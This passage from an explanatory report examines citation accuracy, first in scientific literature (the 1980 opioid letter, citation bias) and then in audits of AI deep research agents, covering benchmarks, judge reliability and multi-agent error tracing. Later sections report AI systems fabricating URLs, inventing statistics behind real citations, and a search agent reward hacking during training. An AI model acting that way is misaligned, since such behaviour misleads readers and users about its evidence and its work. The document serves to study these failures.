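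He also chose a single claim, but other researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports that 51 studies of lung surgery for patients whose bowel cancer has spread cited one another heavily but cited an article questioning the operation only twice. *Selective citation in scientific literature* reports that, in research on the chemical bisphenol A, papers that found harm to health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that did not.

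Chen and colleagues studied the effect of citation chains across science by comparing about 50,000 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair cited the same claim from the same original and matched in field and year, but one also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had itself cited the original. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 points lower for fidelity to the original, on a scale from 1 to 5, and their fidelity tended to be lower when the intermediary's was lower. The average effect is tiny, but it may understate what happens when authors rely on the intermediary alone, because every paper in the comparison also cited the original and the method doesn't establish who read what.

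### How a source loses its limits

A claim can also lose the conditions that made it true even when a paper cites the original source directly. The best-known case involves a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1980. They examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic drug. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction. They concluded that addiction is rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction".

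The letter covers hospital patients without earlier addictions, not people who take opioids at home for months for a bad back. Even for those hospital patients, the records were thin. David Juurlink, who led a later analysis of the letter's citations, told CBS News that the researchers could have missed cases of addiction, including those discovered after patients went home.

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters from the same period had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article had portrayed the letter's conclusions. Of these articles, 439 (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. One article said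 that pain patients without a history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

Neither percentage is a quotation error rate, because the 72.2% would include an article that cites the letter accurately, as evidence about hospital patients, and the 80.8% may include articles that cite it only to criticise it. But since the percentages add up to 153%, at least 53% of all the articles must have used the letter as evidence that addiction is rare without mentioning that the patients were in hospital.

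Reading the letter takes less than a minute, so lack of time is a poor excuse. Its title, *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, may have contributed to the miscitations because it mentions neither the hospital nor the patients' histories. An author who read only the title would have cited the letter the way most of these authors did. Some may have copied the summary from another article, and others may have wanted a stronger claim than the letter offered. Leung and colleagues counted what the articles contained, and those data can't distinguish between these explanations.

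Citations of the letter increased considerably after OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, came on the market in 1995. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis in North America by reassuring doctors. Doctors also received reassurance from the drug's manufacturer, which pleaded guilty in 2007, along with three of its executives, to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about addiction.

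Doctors' views of opioids also drew on an idea with even less evidence. "Pseudoaddiction", a term coined in 1989, is the theory that patients who seem addicted may really have untreated pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that had discussed the theory by 2014. Only 18 added to it or questioned it, using anecdotes or theoretical arguments, and none tested it empirically. In a 2014 article, Ole Bjørn Rekdal calls widely repeated claims without a sound source "academic urban legends". His example is the story that a misplaced decimal point gave spinach its reputation for being rich in iron. Authors have retold it as a warning against careless research, without evidence that the decimal error happened.

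### Citing to persuade or to be polite

Authors may also cite a paper for reasons that have little to do with what it found. *Referencing as Persuasion* (Gilbert, 1977) argues that an author with a new result has to convince readers that it is important and correct, and that the easiest way is to connect it with work those readers already accept. Authors will therefore prefer papers that their audience respects, and may cite one that is only loosely related to their own. This argument challenged the traditional view, associated with the sociologist Robert Merton, that scientists cite to acknowledge the work they have drawn on. *Reward or persuasion?* (Davis, 2009) surveyed the literature and still found two distinct camps, with the one that treats citations as rewards mostly ignoring the other.

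In *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (1975), Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan tried to count how many citations matter to the papers that contain them by classifying the references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics. They called a reference organic if readers needed it to understand the article or the researchers needed it to do the work, and perfunctory if it mainly acknowledged that someone else had worked in the same area. By their count, 41% of the references were perfunctory. Such a classification depends on judgment, and in *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties* (1978), Murugesan and Moravcsik tested whether theirs was reproducible and reported that the tests strengthened the classification.

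A 1985 survey by Terrence Brooks gives Gilbert some support. Brooks asked academics at the University of Iowa about the references in their recent articles, and persuasion was the leading motive of the seven he offered them. His sample was small, and people may not remember or admit why they cited something.

But a perfunctory citation can be accurate. "Several groups have studied this problem" is true if the papers cited after it did study the problem, even if the author learned nothing from them. A persuasive citation can be accurate too, and persuading readers with relevant evidence is part of a scientist's job. An organic citation can misreport the method or result on which the whole article depends. The 41% therefore suggests that many references had little influence on the work that cites them, but it is not an estimate of how many citations are wrong.

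Citation counts don't show how much of this is persuasion. A few papers collect a great many citations, as we would expect if scientists cited respected papers to impress readers, but Simkin and Roychowdhury's model produces the same pattern without any persuasion. In the model, each scientist cites five papers chosen at random and copies each reference in those papers with a probability of 14%. It predicts that about 44 of roughly 18,500 papers in a physics journal will receive more than 500 citations, which matches the real number. The result holds even if the scientists read everything they copy, provided that a paper's quality doesn't affect its chance of being cited.

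### What an auditor can observe

| Process | Observable trace | What remains to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a reference | The same misprint or misquotation in several papers | Whether the author also read the source |
| Dropping a source's limits, or turning a hypothesis into a fact | A mismatch between the citing sentence and the source | Whether the author misread the source, copied someone's summary or exaggerated on purpose |
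| Citation bias | Few citations to critical papers, in a network of every paper on the claim | Whether authors knew of those papers |
| Amplification | Chains of citations that pass through papers without data | Whether the author checked the original data |
| Persuasion or courtesy | Often none, if the citation is accurate | The motive |

Copying a reference from another paper is detectable only when the reference contains an error. If a misprint reappears in a later paper, readers can trace where the reference was copied from. Even proof that an author read the source would not prove that it informed the conclusion, since the author may have read it after reaching that conclusion.

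## Measuring whether the cited source supports the claim

Auditors of AI answers follow much the same procedure as auditors of scientific papers, but programs do most of the checking. An audit can therefore cover tens of thousands of claim–citation pairs instead of a few hundred, though the programs make their own mistakes. These audits measure whether the cited source supports the claim. Programs that check support do no better than chance at detecting whether the AI used the source to produce its answer.

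### From an answer to a score

An auditor begins by splitting the answer into claims. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to break each answer into separate statements. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed program that splits the text into sentences and finds the links. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program assigns it to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. Models often cite this way, but if a link was meant only for the last sentence, the earlier sentences will look like citation errors.

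The auditor then decides which claims need a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) leaves this to an AI judge, a language model that grades answers or checks sources. It instructs the judge to require citations for numbers, comparisons and other concrete facts, but not for transitions or summaries of claims already cited. A claim that needs a citation and has none scores zero. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checks only claims that come with a link, so a system can leave most of its claims uncited without lowering its accuracy score.

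Next, a program fetches the cited pages. In DeepTRACE, about 15% of the addresses returned an error because the page was paywalled or gone. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left these out, as reviewers of scientific audits do with sources they can't obtain. Leaving them out gives a higher score than counting them as failures. If 15 of 100 citations lead to unreadable pages and 60 of the other 85 support their claims, the score is 71% without the unreadable pages and 60% with them.

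Even a readable page may differ from what the model read. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) ran 18 trials of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5, and it wrote every report from search results without opening a page. An auditor who reads the whole page may find support that such an agent never saw. An auditor can also miss support by reading too little. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, less than a thousand words, for the judge that tested relevance. A judge of factual support with the same limit would miss anything further down. In systems with several agents, the agent that writes the report may work from other agents' notes, so annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) check sentences against those notes.

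Finally, a judge compares each claim with its source, and the auditor combines the verdicts into a score.

### Citation recall and precision

The two most common scores are

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / claims that need support

citation precision = citations relevant to their claims / all citations

ALCE, a benchmark that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, made citation recall and precision the standard pair of measures. Recall measures whether a claim's citations, taken together, support it. For precision, a citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the claim by itself and the other citations fully support the claim without it. If the citations together don't support the claim, none of them counts toward precision.

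Suppose a model writes three sentences about Euro 2024:

- Spain beat England 2–1 in the final. (It cites a match report.)
- Spain now has four European titles, one more than Germany. (It cites a page on Spain's titles and a page on Germany's.)
- The final took place in Berlin. (It cites nothing.)

Two of the three claims have full support, so recall is 2/3. Precision is 3/3, because the comparison with Germany needs both pages. Du and colleagues judge each pair of claim and page separately, so only the match report passes and the score is 1/3. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) criticises DeepResearch Bench for judging pairs separately, because a conclusion drawn from several pages may not be covered by any single one.

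Extra citations change the scores in different ways:

| Change to the answer | Recall | Precision | Share of pairs that pass separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Add a second match report to the opening sentence | 2/3 | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| Add an off-topic page to the opening sentence | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Add a page that supports the sentence about Berlin | 3/3 | 4/4 | 2/4 |

Adding citations rarely lowers recall, so a model can raise its recall by citing every page it found. Precision penalizes off-topic pages but not redundant ones. The second match report adds no new information, but citing it doesn't lower precision and raises the pair-by-pair score from 33% to 50%. DEEPRUBRIC's precision test is even looser because a page passes if it supports some of the claim's key points.

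DeepTRACE also measures "citation thoroughness". A judge compares every statement with every listed source, cited or not, and thoroughness is the share of supporting pairs that the model actually cited. In the paper's example, a model makes seven citations, four of them accurate, when ten accurate ones were possible. Its citation accuracy is 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10. This measure rewards redundancy, because a model that cites only one of three listed pages that support a claim scores a third. The full comparison is still useful because it distinguishes claims with the wrong link from claims that no listed source supports.

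### From ALCE to the live web

Rashkin and colleagues wrote their "According to P, s" test for human raters. ALCE automated it with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and drew its sources from fixed collections. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) follows this line of research to later work such as AttributionBench (2024), which tested automated checkers and showed that judging whether a source supports a claim is hard even for strong models.

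Newer benchmarks use live web pages and general-purpose AI judges, but many keep a similar pair of scores. *ResearcherBench* (2025) measures "faithfulness", the share of cited claims that their sources support, and "groundedness", the share of the answer's content that has citations. Its faithfulness score measures only whether a source supports the claim, not whether the agent used that source to write it.

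### Audits of 2025 systems

DeepResearch Bench has 100 research tasks written by specialists in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims and judged whether the cited sources supported them. Among ordinary models with a search tool, citation accuracy ranged from 39% for one of Perplexity's models to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The four deep research agents, which search over many steps and write long reports, scored between 78% and 90%. Gemini Deep Research had by far the most supported citations, about 111 per report. Its accuracy was 81%, which implies roughly 25 unsupported citations per report.

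DeepTRACE covers nine public systems as of 27 August 2025. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to each, more than half of them loaded debate questions such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. *ReportBench* (2025) asked for academic surveys and measured the share of cited statements that matched their sources. Three products appear in more than one of these audits:

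| Deep research product | DeepResearch Bench | ReportBench | DeepTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini | 81% | 73% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 90% | not tested | 58% |

OpenAI's scores barely differ, although DeepTRACE tested a version based on GPT-5. The other two products' scores drop by about 30 points between the outer columns. DeepResearch Bench used a Google model as the judge, so favouritism might explain Gemini's higher score there, but it wouldn't explain Perplexity's even larger drop. The questions and the methods for extracting claims also differed. An accuracy figure for a product therefore means little unless readers know which audit produced it. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) used the same scoring as DeepResearch Bench with stricter prompts and found lower citation accuracy for most systems.

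Some of DeepTRACE's figures are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged 30 statements, about seven of them relevant to the question. Of the relevant statements, 97.5% were not supported by any listed source, so answers averaged far fewer than one supported relevant statement. But the citation counts imply three or four accurate citations per answer. Nearly all of these would have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant, which are typically introductions and closing remarks. Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text.

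SourceCheckup tested medical answers and, according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, found that working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even when models could retrieve sources. Full support for a whole answer is a demanding standard, because if each statement independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 statements has only a 36% chance of being fully supported.

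An unsupported claim can still be true. ReportBench used models with web access to check uncited statements, and the models judged 92% to 99% of them correct, depending on the system. For the same systems, only 45% to 79% of cited statements matched their sources. These results come from different tests, but they suggest that many of the mismatched statements are true and have the wrong link.

### Links to pages that never existed

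In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited pages exist at all. They visited each address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted a dead address as a real page that is now gone if the archive had a copy, and as fabricated if it didn't.

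They applied this to about 23,000 addresses that ten systems cited in DeepResearch Bench. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links were dead, and between 3% and 13% were fabricated by this definition. The distinction is useful for OpenAI's deep research agent, since 10.1% of its links were dead but only 3.5% were fabricated. For four of OpenAI's ordinary search models, the archive had no copy of any dead link, which suggests that the models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results.

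Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents fabricate URLs more often than ordinary search models do (10.7% against 4.8%). But the 10.7% average covers only two agents and mostly reflects Gemini's, which supplied nearly three quarters of the links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for ordinary models.

They call their estimates lower bounds, partly because they didn't count a page as dead if it blocked automated visitors. But they would count a real page as fabricated if it went offline and the archive had never saved it, which pushes the estimate up.

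Fabricated links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell to below 1% for each, from 16.0% for GPT-5.1, 6.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

### Newer models

In an audit published in May 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. They scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. Newer models have since replaced several of those in the table.

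| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The links in these reports nearly always lead to a relevant page, but about half the time the judge found that the page didn't support the claim. Newer versions did not always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.7%, up from 51.8% for Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5.

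Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, a model could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The "42%" drop in their abstract is the average of these two falls in percentage points. They attribute the decline to information overload, but their parser could also explain it. If models write more sentences per link after longer research, the parser will assign more sentences to links that weren't meant to support them. The samples may also be small. For example, the percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 at 70 calls fit 29 supported citations out of 47. If so, noise could explain the smaller changes between limits, but is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's overall fall.

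### Coverage and correctness: citing while writing or afterwards

Saxena and colleagues compared the two approaches on four sets of questions and recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes work. They measured coverage, which is the share of reference citations that appear in the response, and correctness, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A citation is correct if it matches a reference citation.

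| Question set | Afterwards: coverage | Afterwards: correctness | While writing: coverage | While writing: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 75% | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 78% | 12% | 65% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 99% | 26% | 97% | 27% |
| FEVER (fact verification) | 74% | 75% | 27% | 94% |

Citing afterwards gives higher coverage on all four sets, but the difference on scientific papers is tiny. Citing while writing scores clearly higher on correctness only for FEVER, so Saxena and colleagues' description of it as the more precise approach rests largely on that set. The FEVER result is also puzzling, because a harmonic mean of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, yet coverage, which has almost the same definition as recall, was 27%. Both figures can be right only if they were calculated over different items, for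 example if correctness leaves out claims for which the model cited nothing.

Nearly all the methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so the size of the differences may not carry over to current agents. Matching citations to a reference list is also different from testing whether they support the claim, because a page outside the list may support it just as well. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that people score only 69.2% on CiteME, a benchmark of matching citations to scientific text.

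The approaches can also be combined. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) lets a model cite while writing, then compares each citation with the retrieved articles to correct it. This improved the system's overall accuracy by about 15% in relative terms.

### How well AI judges agree with people

All these scores depend on the judge. Researchers who compared AI judges with human annotators got quite different results.

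*Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between GPT-4o mini and the majority vote of three annotators on five ways of classifying citations. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations from clinical answers. A DeepSeek model used as a judge agreed with each annotator about as well (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81) as they agreed with each other (0.85). Whenever the judge and an annotator disagreed, the judge's label was stricter.

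Agreement was lower on long reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with the AI judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a single citation supported its claim. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. Some of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret, and excluding it raised agreement to 75% and 81%. For DeepTRACE, two annotators checked 100 verdicts, and their correlation with the judge was 0.62, which is moderate for a judge that made about 80,000 decisions.

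AI judges can also differ on the same material. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several judges with two annotators. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims out of 102 that one annotator accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient. So an auditor can't assume that AI judges err in a particular direction.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They took a long report on 25 topics, introduced errors into about 60% of its claims, and had eight AI judges check 624 claim–citation pairs. On factual support, the kappas were between 0.58 and 0.70, and the most expensive judge was not reliably better than the cheapest. The judges caught most of the planted errors, from about 86% of the subtlest to nearly all of the plain negations. Their main mistake was rejecting good citations, which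 they did 18% to 47% of the time.

This has consequences for the audit by Onweller and colleagues, because Leung and colleagues used the same pipeline. If a judge rejects 30% of good citations and accepts 5% of bad ones, a system with a true support rate of 75% will score

0.70 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 0.54,

which is what Claude Opus 4.6 scored. Some of the missing support in that audit may therefore come from the judge. How much is uncertain, because the rejection rates rest on only about 115 supported citations from a single report full of deliberate errors. The correct labels aren't entirely independent either. Six AI models proposed them, including two of the eight judges, before a human reviewed them all.

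How partial support is counted can affect the result even more than the judge's accuracy. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in three models' answers to open biomedical questions. The judge found that 37% supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% did not support it. The support rate is 37% if partial support counts as failure and 84% if it counts as success. A second judge, Claude Opus, put the unsupported share at 11% instead of 16%. The survey of cited scientists by Wakeling and colleagues had the same problem with partial support.

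### A judge whose standards changed

Automated checks can fail even at confirming that a source exists, which sounds much easier than judging whether it supports a claim. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports experiments on how training affects fabrication in models that had no search tool and cited works from memory. A program looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases such as Crossref, PubMed and CourtListener and classified it as real, fabricated or unverifiable.

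Naboulsi then labelled 50 citations by hand without seeing the program's verdicts. The program's verdicts matched only 46% of these labels. Naboulsi labelled 44 of the 50 citations as real, so the program must have failed to recognise at least 21 real works. A database lookup can't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one the database doesn't cover.

Adding an AI judge that could search the web raised agreement to 96%, though calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150 citations with more fabrications, the combined system reached 71.9%, against 54.6% for calling everything real. The databases also made the opposite mistake, as 8 of 20 citations they had confirmed as real in this sample were not. Naboulsi labelled both samples alone, so nobody knows how often another person would have agreed with the labels.

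The judge's behavior also changed during the study. It examined 31,980 citations in sequence, and after the first 16,500 the share it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49%. At the same point, the share of verdicts with no recorded checking rose from under 2% to 13%. The judge's level of checking later recovered, but the share it labeled fabricated was still 50%. The mix of citations had hardly changed, so the shift came from the judge. Naboulsi could not establish why the judge changed.

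To check whether the judge or the citations had changed, Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 500 of the earlier citations with the same prompts. About one verdict in six changed. Among the citations from the start of the run, 29 went from unverifiable to fabricated and only three went the other way, so the judge had mainly become more likely to label doubtful citations fabricated. The experimental conditions were spread evenly over the run, and most of Naboulsi's tests found no sign that this shift had distorted the comparisons between them. But an auditor who had scored one system at the start and an identical one later could have found a gap of 12 percentage points between the two.

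## Where citations go wrong inside a research agent

An audit of a finished report can find an unsupported citation, but it can't show how the mistake happened. A deep research agent usually consists of several language models that pass text to one another, and any of them can distort a claim or lose its citation. Researchers who have the system's logs can trace the mistake to the stage where it happened.

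### How a claim reaches the report

AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, divides the work in a typical way. A researcher component sends queries to a searcher, which returns excerpts from the top three pages and a short summary of them. The researcher then writes a note with numbered citations. An orchestrator collects the notes from several researchers and writes the report. (Engineers call each component an agent, as well as the whole system.)

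A claim can become separated from its source whenever one agent or component passes work to another. Each AI-Q researcher numbers its own sources, so "[2]" can mean different pages in different notes, and the orchestrator has to keep them apart. The orchestrator also receives a list of the pages found, so it can cite a page when it has only the title. In MS-Agent, an open-source system from ModelScope, components cite stored notes by codes such as 02e74b, and the orchestrator should replace each code with the URLs of the note's source pages. Some final reports still contain the codes, which readers can't interpret. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the citation sub-agent in Claude's Research feature adds links only after another agent has written the report.

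Claims can also change as they pass from one model to another. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent unsupported claims through chains of five small models, each of which summarised the previous one's text. When all five were the same model, 63% of the claims kept their original meaning. With five different models, only 31% did, and over half of that loss occurred at one model, Mistral 7B. The prompts asked for a "verified" summary but gave the models nothing to verify the claims with, which may have encouraged the models to correct or embellish them.

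Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) discusses when to merge subagents back into a single agent. One reason, according to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), is that every handoff is a summary and loses details. That advice comes from customer projects, not a controlled test.

### Testing each component against its own inputs

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find which component caused an error. It compares each sentence a component writes only with the text that component received, not with the original web pages. If a searcher invents a claim and a researcher repeats it accurately, the method doesn't count the claim as the researcher's error.

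An AI judge, GPT-5 mini, first discards sentences that don't need a citation. It then checks each remaining sentence in five steps:

1. It copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence, and a program confirms that the copies are exact. If the passages together don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
2. It identifies the citations that belong to each passage.
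3. It sets aside the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
4. It identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is insufficient citations.

AI-Q's orchestrator made all four errors:

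- Hallucination: it wrote that a Japanese study of consumers' willingness to pay for food safety pointed to higher spending per unit of food. Parts of this were not in its inputs.
- Uncited input reliance: it explained how a trading model's internal "attention" shows which data mattered, and cited a journal article. The explanation came from a passage in a researcher's note that had no citation.
- Uncited output: a researcher had cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings. The orchestrator repeated the claim without the link.
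- Insufficient citations: it reported how long central banks' reserve investments last on average and cited one World Bank document, but the researcher had credited the figures to another.

The Japanese example may be a post-rationalised citation. The cited page discusses some of the points missing from the inputs, and Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned about them.

The last step can be too strict. If a note credits a claim to two pages and the orchestrator cites only one, the judge sets the passage aside even if that page supports the whole claim. This could inflate the error rates of individual components. It matters less for errors in the final report, because Hirsch and colleagues trace only sentences that the cited pages don't fully support. For each of these sentences, they test the orchestrator first, then the component that supplied the supporting passage,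 and so on until they find an error or reach an original page.

### Many mistakes, and where they start

Hirsch and colleagues ran three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 English tasks from DeepResearch Bench. These systems led the benchmark's open-source ranking in May 2026. For each component, the judge checked up to ten sentences or excerpts per task. The table gives the share that contained a mistake.

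| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, excerpts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summary of one page | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, summary of several pages | 62.0% | none | none |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components made few mistakes when they worked from a single page and many when they merged several. Merging probably causes some of the difference, since a model has to keep track of which fact came from which page. But the components also ran on different models. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both summarised one page at a time, but TrajectoryKit's summaries, written by the small open model gpt-oss-20b, had about 16 times the error rate of MS-Agent's.

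Of the 236 errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced in AI-Q's final reports, they attributed 200 (84.7%) to the orchestrator, 35 to the researcher and one to the searcher. The orchestrator's share is the largest even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often, partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The tracing method also favours attributing errors to the orchestrator, because it starts there and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The orchestrator therefore made the last mistake in 84.7% of the errors, but it may have been the only component at fault in fewer.

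About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations, and the other 30% were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the errors arose in the orchestrator and the rest in the reporter. Nearly all of the orchestrator's errors involved citations. All of TrajectoryKit's errors also arose in the orchestrator, but 95% were hallucinations. Typically, it invented a precise statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the difference comes more from the weaker model than from the system's design, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

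Some errors began much earlier. In one AI-Q run, the searcher wrote in its summary that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with military and civilian users, a claim that appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim and cited two articles whose addresses the searcher had supplied. The orchestrator summarised the researcher's note accurately and kept the links. The claim reached the reader with citations to real articles on the right subject, although both the researcher and the orchestrator had followed their inputs.

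To validate the method, pairs of graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third student settled disagreements. The judge's label matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences (kappa 0.62), while the students agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71. The judge and the students also chose the same supporting passages in 75% of the relevant cases. The judge is reliable enough to show large differences between components, but it will often mislabel individual sentences. With only 50 sentences, its true accuracy could be between about 63% and 86%. Nobody checked its labels for MS-Agent or TrajectoryKit this way.

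### Repairing the handoffs

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two repairs on AI-Q, each on 50 tasks. AI-Q's researchers normally send the orchestrator their notes with page excerpts attached. One repair removed the notes and left only the excerpts. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
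|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Excerpts without notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both repairs raised recall by about 5 points without lowering report quality. But the standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain the gain unless a task-by-task comparison gives a clearer result. The evidence that excerpts improve precision is somewhat stronger.

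The added instruction also changed the kind of errors the orchestrator made. Missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. Uncited input reliance and insufficient citations together must therefore have grown from about 22% to about 47%. The total number of errors fell by much less than half, so the number of these two mistakes probably rose too. The orchestrator may have obeyed the instruction partly by adding citations that didn't cover the whole claim, which readers can't see the way they can see a missing citation.

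Other repairs keep a record of the source with each claim. When Cao and Dou attached each claim's source, evidence and support status to it, over 96% of claims kept their meaning in chains of identical models. The record survived less often, in 84% to 94% of handoffs at each stage. If these losses were independent, the record would survive all five stages about 60% of the time.

A system can avoid this loss by storing the record where no model rewrites it. In *VeriTrace* (2026), a database holds exact quotations and their web addresses, and the model that writes each section cites from the database. *TRACER* (2026) requires every sentence to come with an exact excerpt from a search result or other tool output, and a program can verify the excerpt. An exact match proves that the model had access to the text, but not that the text influenced the sentence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026),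 a survey of such methods, describes tracking individual claims through long runs as an open problem.

### Do the searches, reasoning and answers match?

Many agents write out their reasoning between searches, so researchers can check whether each step follows from the one before. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checked this for several small search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. One of them, Search-R1, answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Its search queries followed from its reasoning 82% of the time, and its final answer appeared in its last piece of reasoning 77% of the time. But its reasoning made proper use of the search results only 56% of the time.

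Search-R1 may still have used the evidence in the other 44% of cases. Another version of the model scored only 24% on the same test because it often went straight from the results to its next query without commenting on them. It still answered 43.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.3% for the version that scored 56%. A model can apparently use a page without writing about it, so its written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it used.

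Zhou and colleagues also built VERITAS, a training method that rewards a model for reasoning from its search results. Across seven question sets, the share of reasoning that used the results rose from 61% to 70%, and correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training, the share rose to 77%, but correct answers reached only 43.3%. They describe this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task better. The same small model gave the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may reflect what that model tends to score highly.

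*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied similar checks to six deep research agents, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Its benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions chosen or altered to provoke mistakes, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use. Only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps were based on an earlier hallucination. More often, the agents relied on what they found early and neglected better material that came later. They also preferred evidence that many pages repeated. Among the most relevant material, they ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones, so a correctly cited report can still be one-sided.

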